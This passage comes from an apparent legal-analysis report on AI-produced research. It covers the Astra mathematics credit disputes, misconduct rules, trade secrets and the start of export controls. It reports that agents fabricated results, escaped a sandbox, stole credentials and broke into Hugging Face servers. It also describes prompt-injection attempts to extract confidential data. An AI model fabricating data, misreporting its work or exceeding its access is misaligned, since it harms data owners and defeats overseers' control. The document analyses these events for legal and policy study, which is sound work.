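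Miller called the company's disregard for earlier work deliberate and "completely systematic", and said that it "points to research misconduct".

OpenAI said it took responsibility for the results' correctness, but Miller was not disputing that the proof is correct. The company's spokesperson also promised small updates to the paper that week, which is a better answer. Mathematicians often overlook an earlier paper, and they normally fix this by adding the citation in a revised version. The Mellin transform is also familiar enough that someone who had never seen the 2016 paper might think of using it here.

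Outsiders can't tell whether the model remembered the idea or came up with it independently. OpenAI published an account of the model's thinking on each problem, but according to Willison, the model wrote these accounts afterwards from reasoning records that the company has kept private. Those records might show whether the model recalled a particular paper, but they might not, because a model can use what it learned in training without naming the source.

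Miller's evidence for a deliberate pattern is weaker than his evidence for a missing citation. He has identified one uncredited argument in one manuscript, and the dispute over the other result is of a different kind.

### The non-sofic group

In mathematics, a group is a collection of operations that one can combine and undo, such as the rotations of a cube. A group is sofic if finite systems can approximate any finite part of it as closely as one likes. Mathematicians had long wondered whether every group is sofic, and Astra constructed one that is not.

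Much of the proof already existed, and the Rényi Institute in Budapest, where the mathematician Gábor Kun works, has explained which parts. Kun had shown that, for groups with property (T), the finite networks that approximate the group break up into separate pieces, each an expander, meaning that every part of the piece has many links to the rest. Kun and Andreas Thom of the Dresden University of Technology had then shown that an approximation built on a single expander puts strict conditions on any other group whose operations commute with those of the first. Their theorem requires a single expander, but Kun's earlier result gives many separate ones.

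Astra found a way to match the separate pieces and extract a single expanding imitation to which Kun and Thom's theorem applies. It then chose a second group that breaks the theorem's conditions. The imitation therefore cannot exist, and the group is not sofic. HUN-REN, the Hungarian research network that includes the institute, says the proof "relies crucially" on the earlier results. Thom called the proof "creative and at the same time elementary".

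Francesco Fournier-Facio, a group theorist at the University of Cambridge, told Scientific American that OpenAI's mathematicians had done their best to credit these ideas in the manuscript. He blamed the company's announcement, which in his view implied that people had reached a stalemate even though Kun's 2016 paper and Kun and Thom's 2019 paper showed otherwise.

OpenAI's wording was literally defensible, since nobody had produced a non-sofic group before and the company had written of progress "on the main result". But most readers would have concluded that the field had been stuck for ten years, and OpenAI was right to change the sentence. Still, an inflated announcement about a paper that cites its sources is not plagiarism. The dispute did not stop the people involved from using the result. Kun and Thom have since strengthened part of the argument, and Fournier-Facio has constructed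 another non-sofic group, as MathWorld records.

A month later, OpenAI was in a harder dispute, over its proof about the Navier–Stokes equations. Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026) discusses questions about unpublished research by outside mathematicians and whether researchers can safely use AI companies' tools on unpublished discoveries. Anyone can compare Astra's proof with a published paper, as Miller did, but if an idea exists only in private notes or a chatbot conversation, the company may hold most of the evidence.

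### What counts as misconduct

The most detailed American rule is Part 93 of Title 42 of the Code of Federal Regulations, which the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) rewrote in HHS's *Public Health Service Policies on Research Misconduct* (2024). The new version governs allegations that institutions have received since January 1, 2026. To find someone guilty, a university or HHS must show that it is more likely than not that:

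1. the person committed fabrication, falsification or plagiarism;
2. this was a significant departure from the accepted practices of the relevant research community;
3. the person acted intentionally, knowingly or recklessly.

Honest errors and differences of opinion are not misconduct. We can test Miller's charge against each condition as if the rule covered OpenAI, and then ask whether it does.

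Fabrication means making up data or results. Lean accepted proofs of all ten results, so Astra did not fabricate them. Falsification includes omitting data or results so that the research record becomes inaccurate. A drug company that ran twenty trials and reported only the successful one could be guilty of this. OpenAI did not say how often Astra had failed, which could mislead readers about the model's ability. The omission could not mislead them about the mathematics, because a proof is valid however many failed attempts came before it.

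Plagiarism is the only form of research misconduct that could plausibly apply. The manuscript used Miller's argument without citing him. The federal definition covers another person's ideas, such as this argument, as well as their words, so it doesn't matter that Astra wrote its own text.

HHS adds, however, that plagiarism does not include "authorship or credit disputes", including those among former collaborators. OpenAI could argue that its disagreement with Miller is a credit dispute. But plagiarism consists of missing credit, so if the exclusion covered every argument about missing credit, it would exclude almost all plagiarism. The phrase more naturally describes disputes between people who worked together, and Miller never worked with OpenAI. An accused researcher would certainly raise the point, and a university committee could reasonably decide either way.

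The second condition is harder to meet. A single missing citation in a 249-page document, followed by a correction, is an ordinary lapse, and a committee would probably not call it a significant departure, though a pattern of such lapses would be different. OpenAI has less excuse than most authors, because it could have asked the model that solved a problem open for decades to look for earlier uses of its own main ideas.

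### State of mind

The third condition, that a person acted intentionally, knowingly or recklessly, assumes a person with a mind. HHS now defines all three terms, which its previous rule, from 2005, used without defining. People act intentionally if they aim to carry out the act, knowingly if they are aware of it, and recklessly if they propose, perform, review or report research "with indifference to a known risk of fabrication, falsification, or plagiarism". During the revision, several commenters asked for examples that would separate careless supervision from reckless supervision. HHS tied the definition to specific risks instead.

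An AI model cannot be the accused. HHS defines the accused as an "individual", the same word that ruled out DABUS as an inventor, and requires investigators to identify the individuals responsible. A committee would therefore have to ask what OpenAI's staff knew when they prepared the manuscript. If nobody there had read Miller's paper, nobody took his idea intentionally or knowingly, and the charge would depend on whether they had been reckless.

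Under *Guidance on State of Mind* (2026), from the Office of Research Integrity (ORI), a committee that finds recklessness needs evidence that the researcher did the work or reported it, knew of a risk of fabrication, falsification or plagiarism, and was indifferent to that risk. Poor practice alone is not enough. Nor is it enough that the researcher should have taken more care, unless he or she knew of the risk in the particular circumstances.

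It would be hard to prove that OpenAI's staff were indifferent to the risk of plagiarism in August. Their search for sources on the non-sofic group satisfied Fournier-Facio, which suggests that they took the risk seriously and missed a paper. The same defense would be weaker later, because by October, when OpenAI promised better citations in future releases, it plainly knew that its model's proofs could contain other people's uncredited ideas.

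A 2018 decision by an HHS administrative judge, *ORI v. Kreipke*, suggests whom a committee might accuse. According to the decision, as quoted in a law firm's alert, *Long-Awaited Changes to Research Misconduct Rules Have Arrived*, lead investigators or authors may be liable even if they only recklessly allowed false or plagiarized material into the work. This principle suits automated research well, because a researcher who sets an agent to work and signs the result is in much the same position as the head of a laboratory. It is harder to apply to a paper signed only by a company, because the committee would first have to find out which employee was responsible.

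### Why the rule does not reach OpenAI

Part 93 covers institutions that apply for or receive money for biomedical or behavioral research from the Public Health Service, the group of HHS agencies that includes the National Institutes of Health (NIH). These institutions can include companies, since HHS lists industrial laboratories among them. But the rule applies only to the work for which a company seeks support, and HHS defines research as the study of biological causes, diseases, treatments and related matters. Even if OpenAI had an NIH grant to study cancer, its work on sphere packing would fall outside the rule.

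The National Science Foundation (NSF), which pays for much American mathematics, has a similar rule. The version that CustomsMobile reproduces covers mathematics and defines plagiarism in the same words as HHS, without an exclusion for credit disputes. It applies to proposals submitted to the NSF and to their results. A professor who used Astra on an NSF-funded project and published the same proof without citing Miller could face an investigation. The rule does not cover OpenAI's work because OpenAI did not do it under an NSF proposal.

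The outcome therefore depends on who paid for the research. Miller could complain to journalists and colleagues, and OpenAI could decide for itself how to respond. OpenAI said within days that it would update the paper, sooner than a university could have finished a first inquiry, for which the HHS rule allows 90 days. But nobody with the power to obtain records examined whether Miller was right about a pattern, which is the kind of question an investigation is meant to answer.

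### The 2026 guidance on AI

Most researchers who use AI in biomedicine do work under the federal rule, and NIH and ORI staff explained how it applies to them in reminders published on May 14, 2026 (NIH 2026). They wrote that researchers may commit misconduct if they intentionally, knowingly or recklessly use AI in ways that depart from accepted practice. Their examples include generating data with AI and claiming to have obtained it another way, and altering images with AI without full disclosure. They also quote the NSF's policy, under which a person can commit misconduct "through the use or assistance of other persons, entities, or tools", including AI. Researchers therefore can't shift the blame to an AI tool, but investigators must still prove the researcher's state of mind.

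NIH also uses sanctions that do not depend on misconduct. It will not consider applications that AI has substantially developed, because it expects an application to contain the applicants' original ideas. It also limits each lead researcher to six applications a year, partly because AI tools have made it easy to write more. Enforcing these rules is much easier than proving recklessness.

ORI published separate guidance on generative AI on August 14, two weeks after OpenAI's announcement, but it created no new offense. As Ankura's *The Research Integrity Challenge Behind ORI's New AI Guidance* explains, ORI told universities not to base a finding only on a detector, a program that estimates whether AI wrote a text or made an image. A detector's result can start an inquiry, but the committee then needs other evidence, such as research records, witnesses or forensic analysis. ORI also warned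 that plagiarism checkers may miss plagiarism in AI-written text. Checkers compare words, and in Miller's complaint it took a specialist who knew the 2016 paper to recognize the idea.

ORI recommends that researchers disclose which AI tools they used and how. *Generative AI in Research*, from the University of Arizona's research office, summarizes ORI's position as "Disclosure helps, but it is not a safe harbor." Disclosure can support a researcher's defense, but the researcher may still have committed misconduct if the AI use departs from what the field accepts. Undisclosed use of AI to generate or process data may be evidence of fabrication or falsification.

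If a generative AI tool alters research data, the researcher has to prove that this was an honest error. This is hard, because some tools alter data without notice. ORI's example is a smartphone camera that automatically enhances a picture. The University of Arizona therefore tells its researchers to keep all their chat logs. According to Ankura, ORI does not specify which AI records to keep, even though they may be spread across personal devices and several AI companies' servers, where they may be hard for a university to recover.

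ORI took a narrower view than NIH of references to papers that do not exist. NIH wrote in May that presenting invented references as real could be data fabrication. ORI pointed out in its August guidance that fabrication concerns data or results, and that a reference is usually neither. An invented reference in the introduction to a cancer study is therefore probably not fabrication, but one in a literature review may be, because there the references are the data. ORI's reading fits the text of the regulation better, though it leaves a very common kind of AI error mostly outside the misconduct rules. Funders and journals can still punish it under their own rules.

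### A worked example: 95 false results

Suppose a researcher with an NIH grant uses an AI agent to run 10,000 simulations comparing two cancer drugs, 5,000 for each. Each simulation records whether the drug reaches the tumor. When a simulation crashes, the agent sometimes invents a plausible result instead of reporting the failure. The researcher knows from an earlier project that the agent does this in about 1% of runs. She checks a random 5% of the results, deletes any false ones she finds, and publishes the rest.

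About 100 of the 10,000 results are false. She checks 500, or one in twenty, so she should find about 5 of the false ones. About 95 remain in the published data.

Her random 5% check was very likely to confirm the problem, since the chance that it would miss all 100 false results is below 1%. But a random check removes false results only in proportion to its size, so hers would remove about five on average. To leave just one on average, she would have to check 9,900 runs, which would defeat the purpose of using an agent.

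If the 95 are spread evenly between the drugs and are no more favorable than the real results, they hardly affect the comparison. If they all belong to one drug and all report success, they could raise its success rate by nearly two percentage points. That could reverse a one-point difference between the drugs, but not a 20-point difference.

Under ORI's test, she performed and reported the research and knew of a risk of fabrication, so the argument would be about whether she was indifferent to that risk. Her lawyer would say that an indifferent person does not check 500 results. The university could reply that she knew from the check what to expect in the other 9,500 and published them as genuine anyway. The university's argument seems stronger the easier it would have been for her to do better. If crashed simulations leave an error message in the log, she could have had a simple program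 search all 10,000 logs in minutes. If they leave no trace, checking 5% and reporting the estimated error rate in the paper might be the best anyone could do.

Reporting the rate would help her considerably. Readers could then judge whether the error might change the result, and it would be hard to call her indifferent. Disclosure might not clear her entirely, because a committee could decide that her field does not accept publishing data the authors know to be partly invented.

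The university might also consider whether she acted knowingly. She was aware that some results were false, though she did not know which. ORI does not let a university find that someone acted both recklessly and knowingly, so the committee would have to choose one.

The pattern of false results could mislead the committee. ORI lists falsifications that all support one hypothesis as evidence that a researcher acted intentionally and knowingly. This makes sense for people, because a careless person's errors should point in different directions. But an agent that has learned in training to produce successful-looking results may invent values that favor the drug its user hopes will work, even if the user never asked for this. The agent's logs would be important evidence in the user's defense.

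Suppose a colleague runs the same agent on the same task but has never measured how often it invents results, and checks nothing. He also publishes about 100 false results, but misconduct would be harder to prove against him. ORI says it is not enough to show that he should have been more careful. The university would have to prove that he knew of the risk in these particular circumstances, and he could say he trusted the tool. General publicity about AI errors would make his claim less believable, but it would not prove what he knew about this agent.

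On this point the rule gives researchers the wrong incentive, because a researcher who measures her agent's error rate creates evidence against herself. Spector-Bagdady, in *The Need for Prospective Integrity Standards for the Use of Generative AI*, expects AI to increase unintentional fabrication, falsification and plagiarism, and calls for standards that tell researchers in advance what to do. To address the incentive, NIH could adopt one such standard as a grant condition, requiring anyone who uses an agent to produce data to measure and report its error rate. A researcher who failed to do so would have broken the terms of the grant, whatever she knew about the agent.

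Universities could also protect researchers who try to avoid errors. Under the Office of Research Integrity's *Guidance on Honest Error* (2025), committees should consider whether the researcher took reasonable steps to ensure accuracy and whether the error was a single event or part of a pattern. The first factor would favor the researcher in the example, but the second would count against them once they had published several papers with the same agent.

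### Invented references and what institutions do about them

Invented references are easy to count because anyone can check whether the cited paper exists, whereas nobody can count the invented measurements in published papers. An audit published in the medical journal *The Lancet* in 2026 found that one in 2,828 biomedical papers contained an invented reference in 2023, and one in 277 did in early 2026, a roughly tenfold increase.

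Even the later figure is well under half a percent of papers. An invented reference shows that no author looked up that source, though not that the paper's results are wrong. An author who skipped that check, which takes a minute, may not have checked the data either. The audit also makes ignorance a less plausible excuse, since a researcher who uses an AI system to write a bibliography in late 2026 has had plenty of warning.

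The preprint server arXiv, where mathematicians, physicists and computer scientists post papers before publication, has responded by suspending authors for a year if their papers show that nobody checked what an AI system wrote, for instance by citing work that does not exist. Unlike the federal rule, this doesn't require deciding whether a reference is data or proving what the authors knew. The offense is signing and submitting an obviously unchecked paper.

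That simplicity can make a suspension harsh. A co-author who contributed a sound statistical analysis and never saw the bibliography could lose a year of posting papers because of a colleague's carelessness. Physicists on large collaborations would find this especially hard to avoid. But arXiv is not declaring anyone guilty of fraud, and a year's suspension does much less damage to a career than a finding of research misconduct, so a lower standard of proof is reasonable.

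A misconduct board has to be more careful, even where the law sets a lower bar. In Sweden, the national board that judges misconduct cases can base a finding on gross negligence. That can include someone who should have seen a risk and did not, who would not be found guilty under ORI's guidance. The board nevertheless dismissed a case about suspect references.

If Miller had complained about an arXiv paper by named authors, arXiv's moderators would have had someone to suspend, although one missing citation to a real paper would not have been grounds for suspension. They would have no such power over a company that signs its papers with its own name and can publish them on its own website.

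## Trade secrets: a training method that an AI discovers

Steven Miller could compare OpenAI's proof with his own paper because OpenAI had published it. But companies usually keep their best methods of training AI models secret and rely on trade-secret law if someone steals one. That law doesn't require an author or inventor, so it can still protect work that copyright and patents don't, but it depends on people in other ways.

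### An invented case

Suppose an AI company called Alder tells its agents to find cheaper ways of training language models. After several thousand small experiments, the agents find a schedule for changing the mix of training data during training. It cuts computation by a fifth, which saves $100 million on a $500 million training run. The agents write a program and a report. Alder's engineers confirm that the program works, but none of them had the idea, and none can fully explain why it saves so much. Seven months later, agents at a rival company, Birch, find the same schedule.

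Copyright doesn't cover methods, and Alder probably can't patent this one because no human conceived it. Alder's remaining protection is trade secret law. The Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016 lets the owner of a secret sue in federal court, and nearly every state has a similar law based on a model statute, the Uniform Trade Secrets Act.

### What Alder would have to prove

According to *Can You Keep (An AI) Secret?* (Gatto, 2026), an owner must show that the information was a trade secret, that the owner took reasonable steps to keep it confidential, and that the defendant misappropriated it.

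Almost any kind of information can qualify. The Ninth Circuit's *23.16 Trade Secret—Defined (18 U.S.C. § 1839(3))*, an instruction that judges can give to juries, covers methods, processes and programs, "whether tangible or intangible". Gatto's examples include model weights and proprietary training methods. The information must also have value because competitors do not generally know it and cannot readily ascertain it by proper means. Courts require only that the advantage be more than trivial, and an advantage of $100 million per training run far exceeds that.

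Reasonable steps usually include passwords, confidentiality agreements and limits on who can open a file. The owner doesn't have to make theft impossible.

Misappropriation means acquiring a secret by improper means, or using or disclosing it without permission, while knowing or having reason to know where it came from. Improper means include theft, bribery, breach of a duty of secrecy and electronic espionage. The U.S. Code (2021) definition excludes reverse engineering (working out from a product how its maker built it) and independent derivation (finding the same thing by one's own work).

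If Birch's agents found the schedule by themselves, Birch has done nothing wrong. A patent would have let Alder stop Birch from using the schedule, but trade-secret law does not. Both companies now own the secret, and either can sue anyone who steals it. Either can also publish it, which would end trade-secret protection for both.

### Who owns a discovery that no person made

The law professor John Sprankling, in *Trade Secrets in the Artificial Intelligence Era*, argues that information generated by an AI system should qualify as a trade secret. Trade secret statutes don't require a human to create the information. The Constitution also lets Congress grant copyrights and patents only to "authors" and "inventors", but Congress passed the Defend Trade Secrets Act under its separate power to regulate interstate commerce.

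Sprankling also gives practical reasons for protecting secrets that AI systems discover. Protection would not stop human researchers from finding the same information independently. A rule denying protection would be nearly impossible to enforce, because no office registers trade secrets and an owner could falsely claim that an employee had the idea. Patent applicants can make the same false claim, but they have to sign a statement.

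Sprankling argues that an AI system cannot own a trade secret because it cannot sue, sign a license or take precautions against theft. A company that runs its own system should own what the system finds, much as an employer owns the copyright in its employees' work. That comparison failed in Thaler's copyright case, but it works better here because a trade secret does not have to come from a human.

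Ownership is less clear if Alder rented its agents from another AI company. Sprankling would let the contract decide and, if it doesn't settle the matter, give the secret to the user, because the supplier of a public AI system normally doesn't know what its customers discover. Whether the schedule is still secret may be a bigger problem for Alder than who owns it. Gatto warns that a claim to secrecy weakens or fails if the supplier keeps copies of the output or the system produces the same output for other customers.

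The law does not require an owner to understand its secret, but Alder would have to describe the schedule precisely enough for a court to distinguish it from common knowledge. If Birch used a schedule with half the same steps, Alder would need to know which steps produce the saving. Its agents could find out by removing one step at a time and repeating the experiments, which is easier to do before a lawsuit than during one.

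### Ten people for a year, or one agent for three days

To decide whether information is readily ascertainable, courts look at the time, effort and expense of acquiring it. Sprankling points out that courts have always measured these by human abilities. In one case, a fireworks company had found its customers through hundreds of hours of cold calls, and the court held that their identities were not readily ascertainable. An AI system might now compile a similar customer list in minutes. Sprankling expects courts to adopt a standard based on what AI can do, which would end protection for some secrets that people created long ago.

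Alder's schedule shows how hard it would be to apply such a standard. Suppose that finding it would once have taken ten researchers a year. At $500,000 each, they would have cost $5 million before any computing. An agent now needs three days and 1,000 chips. At $2 an hour per chip, one attempt costs:

72 hours × 1,000 chips × $2 = $144,000

If every attempt succeeded, Birch could argue convincingly that the schedule was readily ascertainable, since its competitors also spend hundreds of millions of dollars on training. But if only one attempt in 20 finds it, the expected cost is 20 × $144,000, or about $2.9 million. Birch could run all 20 attempts at once and still finish in three days, if it had 20,000 chips to spare.

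The time has fallen by more than 99%, but the expense has fallen by much less. I expect a court would protect the schedule in the second version, because $2.9 million is still a substantial cost, even if any large AI company would pay it to save $100 million. The number of failed attempts therefore matters more than the three days.

Neither side could easily prove that number. An expert who already knows the answer might unconsciously steer an agent toward it, so a fair test would give agents only the general goal of making training cheaper and count how often they found the schedule. Alder, as the plaintiff, has the burden of proof. Sprankling thinks an owner may have to show that no publicly available AI system would produce the same information from a similar prompt. Alder's position would be stronger if its agents ran on a private model that rivals could not use, or if their prompt was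 so long and specific that nobody else was likely to write it.

Even then, the answer could change within months. If the best models kept doubling their computing efficiency every three months, as they recently have on TasteVal, the expected cost of finding the schedule would fall from $2.9 million to about $180,000 in a year. Someone who took the file at the end of that year might be able to argue that it was no longer a secret, even if the same theft a year earlier would have been misappropriation.

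How quickly a rival could discover the method lawfully also affects what a successful lawsuit is worth. Courts often limit compensation or an injunction to the head start the thief gained. If Birch stole the schedule in January but could have found it lawfully that week, its lawyers would argue that it gained three days and saved $2.9 million. Alder would ask for Birch's full savings on training.

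Birch's success after seven months is some evidence that the schedule was easy to find, but it doesn't settle the question. Under a comment in the model statute, which *Algorithmic Opacity as a Principal-Agent Problem* (2026) quotes, someone who reverse engineers a secret through a long and expensive process can also hold a trade secret in the result. If five companies' agents had found the schedule, the case for calling it readily ascertainable would be much stronger. But each company would keep it secret, so a court might never learn that the other four had found it.

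### Working the method out from the product

Birch could also try to learn the schedule from Alder's products. *Cheap Reverse Engineering and What It Will Do* (Mandel, Choksi et al., 2026) examines this route and how AI has changed its cost. It sorts the features of digital products into three groups. Some are visible to anyone who uses or opens the product, and these are not secrets. Others take skill and time to uncover, so the law protects them against theft but not against reverse engineering. The third group, code that runs only on a company's own servers, is out of reach because outsiders can observe its behavior but never obtain a copy.

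AI is moving features out of the middle group. On SRE-Bench, a test of reverse engineering on unfamiliar programs, GPT-5.5 fully solved 4% of the tasks. Four months later GPT-6 Astra, running without safeguards, solved 88% on the first attempt. Mandel and colleagues conclude that, under the logic of current law, the software in downloadable apps and consumer products may no longer be a trade secret. They expect companies to respond by moving as much software as possible to their own servers.

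Alder's schedule is already in the safest group, because Alder uses it only during training and never ships it. A rival can still query the finished model. In *Stealing the mind of a machine*, Karim (March 2026) discusses Anthropic's complaint that competitors had learned from Claude through millions of queries, and asks whether this is theft or just learning. Birch might get a model with similar abilities by training on the answers from Alder's model, but those answers would reveal very little about how Alder trained it so cheaply.

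The law is unsettled on information that a model does reveal. In February 2025 OpenEvidence, which makes an AI assistant for doctors, sued its rival Pathway Medical. According to the law firm Mayer Brown, OpenEvidence alleged that Pathway had run dozens of "prompt injection attacks", which trick an AI system into giving up confidential information. Pathway replied that it had only asked the assistant questions, as any member of the public could. The law firm Steptoe explains that OpenEvidence then dropped its trade-secret claim, so the court never decided whether such prompts are improper means. OpenEvidence withdrew the whole lawsuit in October 2025 after Doximity, another company it was suing, bought Pathway (Bloomberg Law's *OpenEvidence Drops Pathway Trade-Secrets Suit After Acquisition* (2025)).

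The closest precedent is a case about life insurance quotes. Compulife offered them free on its website, and a competitor used a bot to collect more than 43 million in four days. The Eleventh Circuit, a federal appeals court, reasoned that Compulife had invited people to take as many quotes as a human could, but perhaps not as many as a robot could. In 2024 it held that the competitor had violated trade-secret law. Sprankling doubts that courts will extend this reasoning to ordinary uses of AI, because a model that pieces together a secret from many public sources is not taking data in bulk from one competitor's website. Sending millions of questions to a single rival's chatbot would be much closer to what the competitor did to Compulife.

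### Secrets that leave with employees

Most trade-secret cases involve people who change jobs, and AI companies have recently brought several. Elon Musk's xAI sued OpenAI in September 2025, claiming that former xAI employees had taken confidential information, including source code, to OpenAI. Judge Rita Lin dismissed the case in February 2026 but let xAI try again. Claims Journal's *Judge Dismisses xAI Trade-Secrets Suit Against Rival OpenAI for Now* (2026) quotes her explanation: "Notably absent are allegations about the conduct of OpenAI itself". xAI had not alleged facts showing that OpenAI encouraged the employees to steal anything, or that they used stolen secrets once they worked there.

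xAI rewrote its complaint, and Lin dismissed it again on June 15, this time without permission to amend. Asking new employees to talk about their past work is not the same as encouraging them to steal secrets, she held, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Again Defeats X.AI Trade Secrets Suit Over Code, Ex-Staff* (2026). xAI has since appealed to the Ninth Circuit (MLex's *xAI appealing dismissal of trade-secret lawsuit against OpenAI* (2026)).

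Lin's rule makes sense for people, because without it companies could hardly interview anyone with experience. It would suit Alder less well. An engineer who moves to Birch can't carry the schedule in her head, since she never understood it, and copying the file would leave a record. But she may remember that the saving came from changing the data mix late in training. If she mentions this, and Birch's agents then succeed in one attempt in two instead of one in 20, the expected cost of finding the schedule falls from $2.9 million to $288,000. A remark that might once have saved a research team a few months gives Birch the whole method within a week.

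Her remark could be a breach of her duty to Alder, but Birch would be liable only if it knew or had reason to know that. Alder would also have to show that Birch used the information. *The Black Box Problem in AI Trade Secret Litigation*, by the law firm Beck Reed Riden, calls proving use one of the thorniest problems in such cases, and xAI's case ended before reaching it. A finished model shows little trace of its training schedule, but Birch's records might show a great deal, because someone would have had to type the hint into an agent's instructions.

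Apple's pending lawsuit against OpenAI may test how much an owner must show about the new employer's conduct. Apple sued in July 2026, accusing OpenAI and two former Apple employees of scheming together to take confidential information about hardware. Apple later said that at least 11 more former employees had kept or used its information, and called this "misappropriation at the organizational level" (Law360's *Apple Says Even More OpenAI Workers Stole Trade Secrets*). If Apple can prove that, it will have the evidence about OpenAI's own conduct that Lin found missing from xAI's complaint. In October OpenAI accused a former employee of taking its files to Apple and asked for time to consider counterclaims.

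Confidentiality agreements and exit interviews are the usual precautions against such leaks, and neither works on an agent. An agent that can read Alder's schedule and has internet access might include the schedule in a question to an outside service or upload it to a public code repository. Alder might not notice, because its agents write thousands of reports and nobody may yet have read the one that describes the schedule. To show that it took reasonable measures, Alder should restrict access to all its agents' results from the start, whether or not it knows which are valuable. In *Protecting Trade Secrets When AI Agents Go Rogue*, Nealon similarly advises companies to examine their agents' permissions and technical limits.

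### When an agent takes the secret

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents escaped from an isolated test environment, stole login credentials and broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models (Farrell, 2026, *Open AI hit with lawsuit in California over Hugging Face rogue agent*). They downloaded private code and data, and some of the material became public, according to Ritti (2026), in *OpenAI agent breach strains IP rules built around human conduct*.

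Suppose Birch's agents had found the schedule in this way, on Alder's server, while looking for ways to make training cheaper, and nobody at Birch had told them to break in. Breaking in with stolen passwords is clearly an improper means, but Alder would still have to prove that the schedule was a secret and that it had taken reasonable steps to protect the server. Sprankling expects courts to demand stronger precautions as AI systems get better at finding secrets.

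The difficult question is what Birch knew. An agent is not a "person" under the Act, so a court would probably treat it as Birch's tool and ask whether Birch itself had reason to know what the tool was doing. This test is easier for Alder to meet than the recklessness test in misconduct policy, because it can cover a company that should have realized what was happening. If the same agents had broken into other systems before, or Birch had switched off their safeguards, Alder would have a good argument. If this was the first such incident and Birch's monitoring had detected nothing, Alder might lose its claim over the original break-in.

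Birch would be in a weaker position once Alder sent it evidence of the theft. It would then have reason to know where the schedule came from, and further use could be misappropriation. But if someone acquires a secret by accident or mistake, the Act makes them liable only if they learn of the mistake before materially changing their position. If Birch had already spent $400 million on a training run with the schedule, it could claim that its position had changed. Alder would answer that a break-in by Birch's own software does not count as an accident. I think Alder would have the better argument, since Birch chose to run the agents and Alder had no control over them.

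Two lawsuits over the Hugging Face incident may give some guidance, although neither involves a trade-secret claim. Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology, a public interest group, sued OpenAI in September. It alleges that employees or officers caused the access "either with actual knowledge or in willful blindness" (Lotz, 2026, *OpenAI hit with landmark lawsuit following Hugging Face hack*). California's attorney general sued in November, calling OpenAI's conduct a public nuisance. OpenAI replied that it had been singled out for problems that other large AI companies also face.

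A recent California law prevents defendants from escaping liability by arguing that an AI system acted on its own. That would defeat Birch's simplest excuse in a state-law claim. But Alder would still have to prove what Birch knew or should have known, and the state law does not change the federal Act's requirements. According to the law firm Mishcon de Reya, British criminal law may have a similar gap, because the Computer Misuse Act 1990 may not cover a company that negligently or recklessly releases a system that breaks into other systems.

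Agents leave better evidence than human thieves, because their logs can record every command. A hospitality company, Dorsia, is suing a former engineer in New York, partly on the basis of his conversations with Claude. It alleges that he used an account Dorsia paid for to plan his move to a rival, and ignored the chatbot's warning that he would be "toast" if he took confidential information (Law360's *App Says Ex-Engineer Stole Secrets, Used AI To Plan Move*). Dorsia had the records because it was paying for the account, but after an attack by another company's agents, the attacker has most of the records. Hugging Face's chief executive asked OpenAI for every execution trace from its agents and $100 million worth of computing, and OpenAI did not initially agree to either (The Next Web's *Hugging Face is billing OpenAI $100mn for hacking it*). If Alder sued Birch, it could ask the court to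 order Birch to hand over its logs, but it would first need enough evidence of a break-in for a judge to let the case proceed.

### Whether companies will publish less

Automated research gives companies more reasons to choose secrecy over patents. A patent application normally becomes public after 18 months, and if the patent office then rejects it because it has no human inventor, the applicant has neither a patent nor a secret. Sprankling expects inventors who are unsure of the outcome to keep their inventions secret. Training methods are also hard to patent because examiners often reject AI inventions as abstract ideas.

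Secrecy has also become safer in one respect. A company that kept an invention secret used to risk a rival finding it independently, patenting it and demanding payment. Birch's agents found the schedule without a human inventor, so Birch, like Alder, should not be able to patent it. Birch might still get a patent by naming an engineer as the inventor, but Alder could use the agents' logs to challenge it.

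When a training method stays secret, the public loses what it would have learned from a patent or paper. Other researchers cannot check the method or build on it, and officials may not learn that it is dangerous. In Sprankling's example, an AI system designs a biological weapon that could qualify as a trade secret. He wants the law to protect people who report such dangers to the government.

The opposing view is that agents make secrets short-lived. Mandel and colleagues expect innovations to spread very quickly once rivals can copy or reimplement products at little cost. This would weaken the incentive to invent, although, as with patents, discoveries that cost less to make need less reward. If so, it matters little whether Alder publishes its schedule, because Birch will find it within months.

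Birch will rediscover the schedule, but most people won't. A university laboratory with 100 chips would need 30 days for each attempt, so 20 attempts would take 600 days and cost the same $2.9 million. These figures assume the search needs no private information. *Algorithmic Opacity as a Principal-Agent Problem* notes that a company's control over data can prevent others from inventing the same thing independently. If Alder's agents had relied on records of the company's past training runs, a university might never find the schedule. Cheap rediscovery therefore eases the worry that one company will keep a method from its richest rivals, but not the worry that a few companies will know things that independent researchers don't.

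OpenAI's release of 722 mathematics manuscripts shows that AI companies still publish some of what their systems find. Those results brought the company prestige and revealed little that would help a competitor train a model, whereas publishing a training method that saves $100 million would help competitors. Alder could publish such a method after a year or two and lose little if it knew that its rivals had already found it, but it is unlikely to know because they have the same reasons for keeping quiet.

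## Export controls: technical data that an AI writes

A company that keeps its agents' discoveries secret, as Alder does, also gives up the exemption from US export controls that covers most published research. Export controls depend on what information is about and who receives it. They don't require an author, an inventor or a guilty mind, so they extend easily to information that an AI system wrote, although obeying them is much harder.

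### Two sets of regulations

The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) applies the Export Administration Regulations (EAR) to items with both civilian and military uses, such as advanced AI chips. The State Department applies the International Traffic in Arms Regulations (ITAR) to weapons and other defense items on the US Munitions List.

Under the EAR, whether an export needs a license depends on the item, the country and what the recipient plans to do with it, and many exports to allies need none. The ITAR is stricter. *How U.S. Export Controls Risk Undermining Biosecurity* (Bloomfield, Khawam and Schnabel, 2025) explains that almost any transfer of ITAR-controlled data to a foreign person needs government authorization, which can take a month or more to get.

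Under the EAR, information about a listed item is controlled technology only if it is "peculiarly responsible" for the item's controlled performance. BIS gives the example of a product that needs a license if it operates at 400 megahertz or more. Techniques A, B and C let a manufacturer reach 399 megahertz, and adding D and E lets it reach 400 or more, so only D and E are controlled technology.

The ITAR equivalent is "technical data", such as the blueprints, plans and instructions needed to design, make, operate or repair a defense item. The definition, in eCFR's *Technical data*, excludes the scientific and engineering principles that schools and universities commonly teach.

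A deemed export happens when someone "releases" technology to a foreign person inside the United States. Under BIS's *Scope of the Export Administration Regulations*, a release can happen in conversation, in writing, or when a foreign person inspects something that reveals the technology. The release counts as an export to the person's most recent country of citizenship or permanent residency. A foreign person is anyone except US citizens, green-card holders and certain protected groups such as refugees. An American who tells a Canadian colleague about controlled technology in a Manhattan office is exporting it to Canada.

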